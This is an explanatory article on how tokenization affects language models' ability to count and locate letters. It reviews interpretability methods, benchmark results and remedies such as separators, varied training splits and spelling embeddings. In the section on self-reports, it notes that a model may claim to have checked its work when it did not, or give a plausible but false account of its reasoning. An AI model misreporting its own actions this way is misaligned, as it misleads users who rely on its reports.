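# Tokenization and the reliability of language models' reports about their own context

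## How a language model receives text, and what it can report about it

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it, one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them questions about the text they are processing, such as how many times a letter occurs in a word, how long a passage is, or whether the essay the model has just written is under its word limit. The answers are self-reports, meaning statements a model makes about its context, output, settings or internal processing. The context is all the text the model is currently processing, including the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Self-reports about text are easy to check, and models that write fluent essays still get some of them wrong.

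The usual explanation is tokenization. Before the model receives a text, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts it into chunks called tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a video lesson, attributes models' trouble with spelling, reversing strings and simple arithmetic to this step. Tokenization explains some errors well, but it can hardly explain all of them. If a model claims to have counted twice when it has not counted at all, tokenization is not the cause. Telling such cases apart requires some knowledge of how models process text.

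### Building a tokenizer

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts with every word in a body of text as a string of single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary has reached the size its designers want. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with four words and four merges, in which a dot marks the end of a word:

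| Merge | low | lowest | newer | wider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r · | w i d e r · |
| r + · | l o w · | l o w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| l + o | lo w · | lo w e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| lo + w | low · | low e s t · | n e w e r· | w i d e r· |
| e + r· | low · | low e s t · | n e w er· | w i d er· |

At the start, five pairs tie at two occurrences each, so the order of the merges depends partly on how the program breaks ties. The ordered list of merges is the tokenizer. To split a new word, the program breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Lower", which was not among the four words, becomes two tokens, "low" and "er·". Because the merges are based on frequency, common words tend to become single tokens and rare ones several fragments, which may or may not match the words' grammatical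 parts.

Tokenizers for current models usually start from bytes, units of computer storage with 256 possible values, so that they can handle emoji and Korean as well as English. Models could in principle process bytes directly, but Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that this would turn every text into a very long sequence, which takes a lot of computation to process. A token stands for about four bytes on average, according to an estimate in the documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software.

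The blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* shows that OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these chunks as the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. A human reader can see one r in "str" and two in "berry", but the number 15717 doesn't indicate which letters its chunk contains. Anyone with the tokenizer's table can turn the numbers back into the exact text, but the model receives the numbers without their spellings.

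The split also depends on the surrounding text and on the tokenizer. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) explains that tokenizers usually attach a space to the word that follows it, so the same word can be split into different tokens at the start of a line and in mid-sentence. For GPT-4o, a later model, "strawberry" with a space in front is a single token, number 101830. If someone types the word with spaces between the letters, the model receives a separate token for each letter. Tokenizers from different companies differ further, so a token count makes sense only for a named tokenizer. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) lists "antidisestablishmentarianism" as five tokens for Gemini, six for GPT-5 and nine for the early Llama models. Two tokenizers can also split a word in different places but produce the same number of tokens. The encodings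 for GPT-4 and GPT-4o both make six tokens of that word, but one has "establish" and "ment" where the other has "est" and "ablishment".

### From token to answer

The model uses the number 496 only as a row number in the embedding table and does no arithmetic with it. The table has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, which can have thousands of entries in a large model. The model also uses information about the token's position in the text. In the classic design, this is a second vector that the model adds to the first.

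If the row for 15717 contains any information about the two r's, the model learned it during training. A model cannot read a token's letters from the token itself, but it can learn them from indirect evidence, which is plentiful in its training texts. People spell words out, misspell them, write them in capitals (which changes the tokens), and post computer code that splits them up.

From here on, each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Every layer of the model reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, one step is

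h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. Because layers only add, the final vector is the original embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions, and what one layer writes stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it by writing the negative. All the numbers that the model computes along the way, in the stream and inside the layers, are its activations.

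A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, so something stored at "str" can reach "berry". Attention is made up of components called heads. Each head scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position's stream. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

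Each position in a text can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If a user pastes in a long passage and then asks how many commas it has, the question cannot affect how the model processes the passage. The model has to work out the count from whatever information it already stored at those positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the context, and the process repeats for the next token. When a model answers that "strawberry" has three r's, "three" is a token that scored well at that point. It may have scored well because the model counted correctly, or because the model learned that "three" tends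 to follow text like this. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues consider has no layers and can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger models also contain this direct path from the current token to the scores, along with far more elaborate ones.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, loosens this limit. If a model first writes out the letters of "strawberry" one by one, its context contains them as separate tokens, and the model can use any running count it writes beside them at later positions.

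### Probes and lenses

A model produces its answer one token at a time, but the residual stream behind each token holds thousands of numbers. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes linear probing as a common technique for finding out what information those numbers encode. To probe for the number of r's in a word, researchers would run the model on many words with known counts, save the activations at some layer, and fit a simple classifier or regression that predicts the count from the activations. If it also predicts well on words it was not fitted to, the count is encoded at that layer.

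Probing evidence is correlational, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses. A successful probe may find a count in the activations that no later layer reads. A probe can also miss a fact that is present, because the model could store it in a form that a linear method doesn't detect. To test whether the model uses the fact, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, which van Duijn and colleagues explain, they run the model on two different inputs, copy selected activations from the first run into the second, and measure how much the second run's answer changes. If the patched run gives almost exactly the first run's answer, the copied activations are enough to carry the information in question.

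The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, with no fitting. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Comparing these provisional predictions across layers shows where "two" becomes more likely than "three". The output from early layers is often gibberish because they do not yet store information in the format the unembedding uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) addresses this by training a small translation step for each layer. Both lenses show only what is relevant to the next token, so finding a fact that the model represents for another purpose may require a probe.

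### What a model can report, and on what evidence

Self-reports come in four kinds, which differ in the evidence the model has for them.

The simplest reports concern the text itself, such as how many r's or words it contains, or which line comes third. The evidence is in the context, but as tokens. To count letters, the model relies on what it learned in training about each token. To measure length, it has information about position, but positions are counted in tokens, so the model would need to convert them to words or characters. An outside reader can check any of these reports against the text.

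Once a model has written something, its words are part of the context, so facts about them are similar to facts about the other text there. A statement about an answer it has not yet written, such as "I'll keep this to 100 words", is a forecast, and the only evidence for it is whatever plan the model's activations hold at that moment. A model can also make claims about its actions, such as "I checked the list twice". If it did the checking in its chain of thought, there is a visible record. Otherwise, it may still have done something equivalent within its layers, but people often write that sentence, and a model can produce it without having checked anything.

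A model can also report how it reached an answer. A written chain of thought is some evidence of this, though it can leave out what determined the answer. The other possible source is the model's earlier computation, since attention at a given layer can read what earlier positions held just before that layer. Results from a late layer are therefore readable only by layers that are later still, and what the final layer adds passes on only through the token the software picked. A model can use this earlier computation in its account, but it may not do so in a given case, and it can always give the explanation a person would typically give. A plausible account that does not describe what happened is called a confabulation.

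Claims about settings or internal states are the hardest to assess. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The software divides the logits by it after the last layer has finished, so no activation contains it, and unless someone states the value in the prompt, the model can only guess from how erratic its own text looks. Internal states, by contrast, are the activations themselves. A model introspects when its report of these states depends on the states and not on inference from visible text. This requires privileged access, meaning information about the model that the model can use and that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs cannot. But a model can produce fluent first-person reports without introspecting. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the human texts models learn from are full of descriptions of thoughts and feelings, and that the same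 model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it.

### Three ways a report can fail

Suppose a model says that "strawberry" has two r's. One possibility is that the count is *not encoded*, meaning that the number three cannot be recovered from the model's activations at the point where the answer forms. Training may never have supplied the token's spelling, or the model may be able to retrieve the letters but not have counted the r's. Whether the count is encoded can change as the model writes, so the same model may encode it a few lines later, after spelling the word out.

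The count may instead be *encoded but not expressed*. In this case, a probe recovers "three" from a middle layer, but the model still answers "two". The later layers may not read the part of the residual stream that holds the count, or other contributions may outweigh it by the time the logits form. Better access to the letters would not obviously help such a model, because it already encodes the correct count.

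The model may also answer *from habit, without checking the fact*. It could check by spelling the word or rereading what it wrote, but instead it gives a likely answer based on the question's wording. "Two" is a common answer to questions about doubled letters, and "yes, I'm sure" is a common reply to "are you sure?". This failure has little to do with tokenization and can occur just as easily with facts stated plainly in the context.

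The last two cases can overlap, since the activations can encode a count that goes unused while the model answers from habit. Different tests help distinguish the cases. A probe gives evidence about whether the fact is encoded. Changing the text so that the true answer changes, while keeping the question the same, shows whether the model's answer follows the fact. Intervening on the activations can show which part of the stream the answer depends on. Correct answers need the same scrutiny. The strawberry question has circulated so widely online that a model could have learned "three" as a stock reply, which would not help it with other words.

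## Counting and locating letters within a word

In 2024, miscounting the r's in "strawberry" became the internet's standard example of a strange AI failure. In *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) recalls that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. The strawberry question has since lost most of its value as a test. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answered it correctly in November 2025 when asked directly, and screenshots from January 2026 suggest that companies had trained recent models on it. Small changes to the question still caused mistakes. Gemini failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a distracting parenthesis. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found that ChatGPT still miscounted the n's in the days of the week, and that Google's AI Overview,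 the summary above its search results, reported p's in "Google".

Screenshots prove that errors happen but give little evidence of how often. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) is mostly about whether preselected options can steer AI shopping agents, but it includes a letter-counting test that gives error rates for six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which have since released stronger models. Two of the test's five questions ask for the number of r's and w's in "raspberry", which has three and none. The others use invented words, which a model can't have memorised, and ask for the w's in "waspbewwy", the s's in "laspbelly" and the b's in "baspbebbby". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning (a separate chain of thought) switched off and 100 times with it on.

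| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Answers that spell out the word, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. I would not treat 80.3% as a general accuracy rate, because it comes from five questions and the models' errors were very uneven. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 got "waspbewwy" wrong all 100 times but counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" correctly 90 times.

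The last column accounts for much of the difference between companies. Switching reasoning off removes the separate chain of thought, but the Claude models then usually spell the word out in the answer itself, while the OpenAI models reply in one short sentence. Only the OpenAI rows therefore come close to measuring how well a model counts without writing the letters down, and in those rows the smaller model got even "raspberry" right only 5 times in 100. Spelling the word out doesn't guarantee a correct total. GPT-5.4-mini still got "waspbewwy" wrong 19 times in 100 with reasoning on, and some chains of thought list the letters correctly before the model gives the wrong number.

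### Learning to spell without seeing letters

To spell out a word, a model has to rely on what it learned in training about each token's letters. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much of this information the embedding table holds. They trained a small network on 32,000 tokens to spell each one from its row in the table alone, then tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9% of the test tokens perfectly using GPT-2 Medium's rows, and none when they replaced the rows with random numbers. Some of that success came from closely related tokens in the training set, since learning to spell "dog" helps with "dogs". After Itzhak and Levy removed these, the figure fell to 16.5%.

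Itzhak and Levy also trained a RoBERTa model, which learns by filling in missing words, starting with embeddings that already encoded how each token is spelled. Within 1,000 training steps, it was doing no better than an ordinary model. They suggest that models quickly learn whatever spelling they need. Filling in missing words may also require very little spelling, in which case training gives a model only a weak reason to learn more.

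Detecting whether a token contains a given letter is easier than spelling the token. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained a separate classifier for each letter on token embeddings and reported a score of 93.7 for GPT-J, where guessing gives about 50. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that this score applies only to the letter z. When they repeated the test across the alphabet, GPT-J's accuracy was 88%. It fell to 84% once they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, because a longer token is more likely to contain any given letter. GPT-2 reached 75.5% on the matched test. These results show that the embeddings encode some information about letters, but less than the 93.7 score suggested.

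Some of the information about a word's letters comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so an embedding that marks a word as an adverb also indicates that it probably contains a y. To measure this effect, Kaushal and Mahowald trained classifiers on grammatical categories alone. The better version scored 61, well below what the full embeddings allow.

Kaushal and Mahowald also point to the many ways in which a tokenizer splits the same word. GPT's tokenizer has a single token for "dictionary" with a space in front, but without the space it produces "d" and "ictionary". The plural without a space becomes "d", "iction" and "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". A model could memorise how these fragments relate, but learning their letters is a more general solution. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word like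 "dictionary" is split in over 200 different ways in a large sample of training text. In a small experiment with simple word embeddings, they gave 5% of words a random alternative split, and the letter score rose from 63.2 to 66.0. At 50% it dropped to 62.3, probably because the model then saw each token too rarely.

Sato and Sasano trained small models on deliberately damaged text. In one version, they replaced every letter with a random one, so a model should learn nothing about spelling. The letter classifiers scored 50% when whole words served as tokens, as expected, but 58.2% with byte-pair tokens, because the tokenizer's merge order leaks information about letters. A tokenizer that merges b with c early splits " abcd" into " a" and "bcd", while one that merges c with d first splits it into " ab" and "cd". Which tokens appear next to each other therefore depends on the letters inside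 them, and a model trained to predict the next token learns this pattern.

English spelling reveals much more about the letters in a token. Sato and Sasano cut words into chunks of three letters, ignoring merge rules. Accuracy was 50.1% for chunks at the start of a word but 80.3% for later chunks, because the preceding letters limit what can follow. Grammatical endings and links between sound and meaning, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope", each contributed three or four percentage points. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that word lists and spelling rules in the training text also helped, and larger models have seen far more of both than the very small ones they tested.

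### Why the ability appears late

All this evidence is indirect, and writers have little reason to state which letters a word contains, since readers can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is to learn letters under these conditions. They built artificial vocabularies in which each word is a random string of four, six or eight letters. Each word has its own token, and so does each letter. They then trained small models on 19 tasks, none of which involves counting. Seven only require moving, replacing or deleting whole words, while the other 12 involve letters, for example deleting every r or writing each word backwards. A word with a missing letter has no token of its own, so it appears as a string of single-letter tokens. The models could learn the link between words and letters only from such examples.

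The models learned the word tasks easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later for larger vocabularies and longer words. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, it had not happened after 750,000 training steps in a model with 10 million parameters. It took 180,000 steps in a model with 45 million parameters and 81,000 in one with 150 million.

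Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise with percolation, a theory about when a network becomes connected. Draw the words on one side of a page and the letters on the other, and add a line whenever the model learns that a word contains a letter. At first the lines form small separate clusters. Past a threshold, almost everything joins up, and the model can apply what it has learned about letters to words in general. The theory predicts that the number of steps needed is proportional to

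√(|V| · K)

where |V| is the number of words in the vocabulary and K the number of letters per word. When Cosma and colleagues rescaled their training curves by this quantity, the rises for different vocabulary sizes lined up. By the formula, going from 8,192 words of four letters to 32,768 words of eight should delay the rise by a factor of about 2.8.

Some of the abruptness may come from the scoring, which gave credit only for a perfect answer. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that in earlier work less strict measures shifted at the same point. Sato and Sasano's letter classifiers, however, improved steadily during training, from 61.4% to 66.7%. The two findings are compatible, because a model could learn facts about letters gradually and still fail to rewrite a whole sentence correctly until it has learned nearly all of them.

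The artificial language consists of random strings with no grammar or spelling rules, so it lacks most of the cues identified by Kaushal and Mahowald and by Sato and Sasano. Real text has those cues, but when Cosma and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, their small standard model never learned the letter tasks. Real words vary in length and some are much rarer than others, which seems to have outweighed the extra cues. The results for wider models suggest that size helps a lot, so these failures may not apply to commercial models, which are thousands of times larger than any of the models tested.

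### Fetching letters one at a time

Larger models learn to spell. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four open models with around seven billion parameters a few spelled-out examples and then a new token to spell. They used only tokens that begin a word and have at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them correctly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 59%.

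The embeddings can't explain this performance. Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict a token's first five letters from its embedding, using small neural networks after linear probes failed. For three of the four models, these networks recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell with each later letter and dropped further below the model's own spelling accuracy. The rest of the spelling must therefore come from later in the model.

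To find out where, they ran the same kind of probe on the output of each layer, at the position just before the letter the model was about to write. If a model had written "t o" while spelling "token", for instance, they checked whether the activations there encoded a k. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dropped in the middle and then jumped at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, a little under halfway through Llama 3. In three of the four models, this was also the layer with the most attention to the original token. The model seems to retrieve the next letter from the original token at that layer.

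The jump in probe accuracy partway through the layers, and its match with attention, are better evidence of how the model retrieves a spelling than high accuracy in the final layers. By then the model is about to write the letter at that position, so the probe may be picking up an answer that has already formed.

The experiment also doesn't show that a model can count letters without spelling the word out. A model that spells a word can deal with one letter at a time, but to answer "three" straight away, it must find all the r's and add them up before writing anything. Hiraoka and Inui themselves doubt that success at spelling carries over to less familiar tasks, such as spelling a word backwards. A gap between spelling and immediate counting would help explain why GPT-5.4 does so much worse on "waspbewwy" when it answers at once.

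### CharBench

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is the largest test of such immediate answers. It uses 175,000 strings drawn from a large text collection, balanced across lengths from 4 to 10 characters, in four kinds of question. Two ask how often a letter occurs (s in "mississippi", 4) and how many different letters the string has ("balloon", 5). The other two ask for the position of a letter's first occurrence (e in "cheese", 2) or its last (n in "cinnamon", 7), counting from zero. The prompt required only the final number, so the models could not spell out the word first.

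| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
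| Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

All seven models predate 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now. Uzan and Pinter chose these models partly because the tokenizers are public, which let them compare each model's errors with how its tokenizer had split the word.

Counting a letter's occurrences was the easiest of the four tasks, with an average accuracy of 77%, against 44% and 32% for finding positions. Some of this gap is probably due to guessing. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so "one" is a good guess for a count, while no single position is nearly as likely to be right. The errors are consistent with this, since the models tended to undercount and their accuracy fell as the true count rose, most steeply for Mistral 7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found the same habit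 in small Gemma and Qwen models, which answered "1" for most words and had an accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing.

On the last-position task, models tended to give numbers that were too high. A model that located the letter correctly but counted from one instead of zero would make the same error, which makes the position scores harder to interpret.

Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers correlate with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases. The table gives the average correlation across the seven models, with GPT-4o's in brackets.

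| Property | Count a letter | Find first position | Find last position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the word | −0.21 (−0.10) | −0.19 (−0.14) | −0.19 (−0.18) |
| Correct answer | −0.31 (−0.34) | −0.31 (−0.17) | 0.07 (−0.13) |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 (0.01) | 0.00 (0.06) | −0.04 (0.02) |
| Length of the token containing the letter | not applicable | −0.23 (−0.25) | −0.15 (−0.26) |

The number of tokens in a word has little effect on how well models count or locate its letters. Counting gets harder as the true count rises and, to a lesser extent, as the word gets longer. Success at locating a letter depends on the length of the token that contains it, and for GPT-4o this matters more than any other property tested. This makes sense if a model knows roughly how long each token is. It can then locate a letter that is a token by itself by adding up the lengths of the tokens before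 it. To locate a letter inside an eight-letter token, the model also needs to know the order of the letters within the token, and Hiraoka and Inui found that embeddings encode little of that order beyond the first letter.

The averages for the last position are harder to interpret because several weaker models seem to have guessed. GPT-3.5 was right much more often when the letter was near the end of the word, which would happen if it simply tended to name late positions. GPT-4o shows no such pattern, so its figures are more informative. Still, a correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether an answer is right.

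### Is tokenization the main cause?

Before CharBench, researchers disagreed about whether tokenization causes counting errors. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, argue that it does. They acknowledge that a model's fixed number of layers limits how far it can count without a chain of thought, but GPT-4 made mistakes even on words of 3 to 10 letters, which its layers should have been able to handle without one. They conclude that the problem lies in the tokens the model has to count from. If the model hasn't learned how many r's the token "str" contains, its total is wrong from the first step, however well it counts.

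They supported this by changing how the tokenizer splits strings of random letters. With chain of thought, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on strings of 10 to 20 letters rose from 46% to 97% when punctuation forced every letter into its own token, though without chain of thought it reached only 51%. *StringLLM* (2024) also blames tokenization, arguing that tokens don't contain enough information about characters. But its models improved by 39 to 57 percentage points after further training on string tasks, with no change to their tokenization. The models in that test answered by writing short programs, so some of the improvement may be in programming rather than spelling.

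The case against tokenization as the main cause of letter-counting errors rests on which words models get wrong. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to list the letters in each of 10,000 words with their counts, and marked a word as wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o did best but still failed on 17% of the words, while models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%. Word frequency made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that models fail on words whose spelling they have rarely encountered. Errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30) and most strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the letters in a word but can't count them.

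The habit of answering "one" explains this only in part. A model that writes "1" beside every letter will get the unrepeated ones right, but it still has to know which letters to list. So Fu and colleagues' evidence that models recognise letters is fairly good, at least for models that are allowed to write the letters out as they go.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) also rejects tokenization as the explanation. It used 500 random words and four kinds of question, including whether "raw" is part of "strawberry" and how many characters the word has. Uzan and Pinter note that Xu and Ma separated the letters with extra characters, as Zhang and colleagues did, but reached the opposite conclusion. Uzan and Pinter consider the method unreliable because the separators make the text longer and unlike what the model saw in training. CharBench avoids this problem by leaving the words unaltered.

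I think much of the disagreement comes from using "tokenization" to mean both the way a tokenizer splits a particular word and the fact that it merges letters at all. CharBench comes close to settling the question about splits, at least for older models that answer immediately. The number of tokens in a word makes little difference to counting, while long tokens make positions harder to find. Fu and colleagues' correlations also concern splits. None of this shows what would happen if the letters had never been merged. The letters of "strawberry" are equally hidden whether the word is one token or three, so comparing tokenized words with one another can't detect a problem they all share.

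The 2026 results show that a model can overcome this handicap. GPT-5.4 scored 0 out of 100 on "waspbewwy" with reasoning off and 100 with it on, although it received the same tokens both times. The model could recover the letters by writing the word out. For a model like this, tokenization adds a step that a human reader doesn't need, and an immediate answer leaves little room for both that step and the counting. Experiments that change the model's input are needed to measure how much of the remaining difficulty would disappear if it received the letters directly.

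## Giving models access to individual letters

Giving models access to individual letters usually reduces letter-counting errors, sometimes a great deal. Researchers have done this by changing the prompt, the training data, the embeddings and the units of text that the model receives, to test whether models miscount because tokens hide the letters. If so, the errors should disappear once every letter is visible, but none of these changes has removed them by itself.

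### Separating letters in the prompt

The simplest test puts separators between the letters and leaves the model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each range of lengths, and asked GPT-4o mini to count one of the two letters. They wrote each string in four ways. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges two to four letters into one token. Spaces alone, or commas with spaces, keep the letters apart, but the tokenizer often attaches the separator to the letter. Quotation marks combined with commas give each letter its own token. The model answered either immediately or after a chain of thought with a running count. The table shows how often it counted the a's correctly.

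| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, running count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aabab | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| a a b a b | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| a, a, b, a, b | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| "a", "a", "b", "a", "b" | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, neither remedy worked alone. Giving each letter its own token barely changed the accuracy of immediate answers, which stayed close to the 3% to 4% expected from guessing. Keeping a running count over a plain string made the answers worse, probably because the model lost letters while breaking up chunks like "abaa". Its wrong answers in that format were all undercounts. With both remedies, accuracy reached 56.1%, and most of the remaining errors were undercounts of one to three.

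Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with a running count. Its score on the longer strings rose from 50.6% to 91.4% when commas and spaces separated the letters. With quotation marks, it scored slightly lower, at 87.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra punctuation made the chain of thought too long for the model to follow reliably.

With real words, however, *LLM The Genius Paradox* found no noticeable improvement from adding separators or from overriding the tokenizer to supply single letters without separators, and some models got worse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, also overrode the tokenizer and found a modest gain. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to count the most common letter in words of 5 to 10 letters that normally form a single token. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when each letter was its own token, so the model still miscounted in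 about a quarter of the words.

Two differences probably explain why Zhang and colleagues saw much larger effects. Their biggest gains came when the model kept a running count, which the tests on words did not require. Their strings were also random, so the model couldn't have learned the spelling in advance. Hiraoka and Inui found that Llama 3 8B can already spell most single-token words, so separating the letters of those words adds little information.

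Uzan and Pinter object that separators make the text unlike anything in training, and the same objection applies to overriding the tokenizer. Zheng and colleagues found that, across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance when its input was split into single characters, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. The models appear to treat such text as misspelled. Scores also fell by between 6 and 15 percentage points on CUTE, a benchmark of questions about spelling and rearranging text. In a test that splits words into letters, the unfamiliar input can therefore lower scores, so a small net gain could understate the benefit of access to the letters.

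Tokenization can greatly affect accuracy on other tasks. Llama 3.1's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Grouping the digits so that the columns lined up was enough to produce this gain, without making single digits visible.

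### Varying the splits during training

A model trained on separated letters would not find them strange. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, expose a model to many different splits during training and then let it use the ordinary tokenizer afterwards. Their procedure has two steps:

1. Tokenize the training text as usual.
2. Pick a token at random and, if two other tokens in the vocabulary spell the same text, replace it with that pair. Repeat this for a set fraction of the text's length, by default one attempt for every ten tokens.

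Suppose the vocabulary contains "hug", "hu", "ug" and the single letters. If the procedure picks "hug", it replaces that token with either "h" and "ug" or "hu" and "g". A later pick may split "ug" again, leaving three single letters. The text never changes, but the model receives "hug" in some sentences and its parts in others. Learning that they are equivalent makes it easier to predict what follows. Kaushal and Mahowald had found a small benefit from random splits in simple word embeddings. StochasTok applies the idea to whole language models and works with any existing vocabulary.

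Sims and colleagues pretrained models with 50 million parameters using either normal or varied splits, then trained each one on multiple-choice word games, such as picking which of "reason", "step", "continent" and "their" has the most n's. All models used the ordinary tokenizer for the games. Those pretrained with varied splits quickly became almost perfect, while those pretrained with normal splits never reached high accuracy. Varied splits did not reduce performance on standard language benchmarks. GPT-2, which was already pretrained, also became much better at learning the games after 7,000 more training steps with varied splits. The same number of steps with normal splits had no effect.

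The letters were as hidden from the model during the games as they are from any commercial model. The difference was in what the model had learned about its tokens, which is good evidence that training can make up for much of what the tokenizer hides. However, the practice and test questions used the same 1,000 common words, so the result shows that varied splits make facts about letters easier to learn, not that the model had learned them before the games began. Choosing between four words is also easier than giving a number, and all the models were tiny by current standards.

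In a separate experiment, Sims and colleagues trained the small models on addition. A model trained only on numbers split into single digits did almost perfectly on sums in that format but failed on the same sums when the numbers were split differently. The model trained with varied splits succeeded with every format, including ones it had not seen in training.

### Adding spelling to the embeddings

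It is also possible to keep the tokens and put their spelling into the vectors that the model receives. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* adds 256 new vectors to the embedding table, one for each possible byte. An English letter is one byte. For a token such as "str", the model looks up the vectors for s, t and r, rotates each by an amount that depends on its place in the token, and adds them up. It then averages the result with the token's ordinary embedding:

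e(t) = ½ [ e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σ R_i b_i ]

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding of token t, b_i is the vector for its i-th byte, R_i is the rotation for position i, and α scales the sum so that the spelling counts about as much as the ordinary embedding. The sum covers the first 16 bytes, and shorter tokens get padding. Without the rotation, "str" and "rts" would have the same spelling vector.

The largest models in the experiment have about 900 million parameters and were trained on the same data, with and without the spelling vectors. The test words had 4 to 10 letters.

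| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

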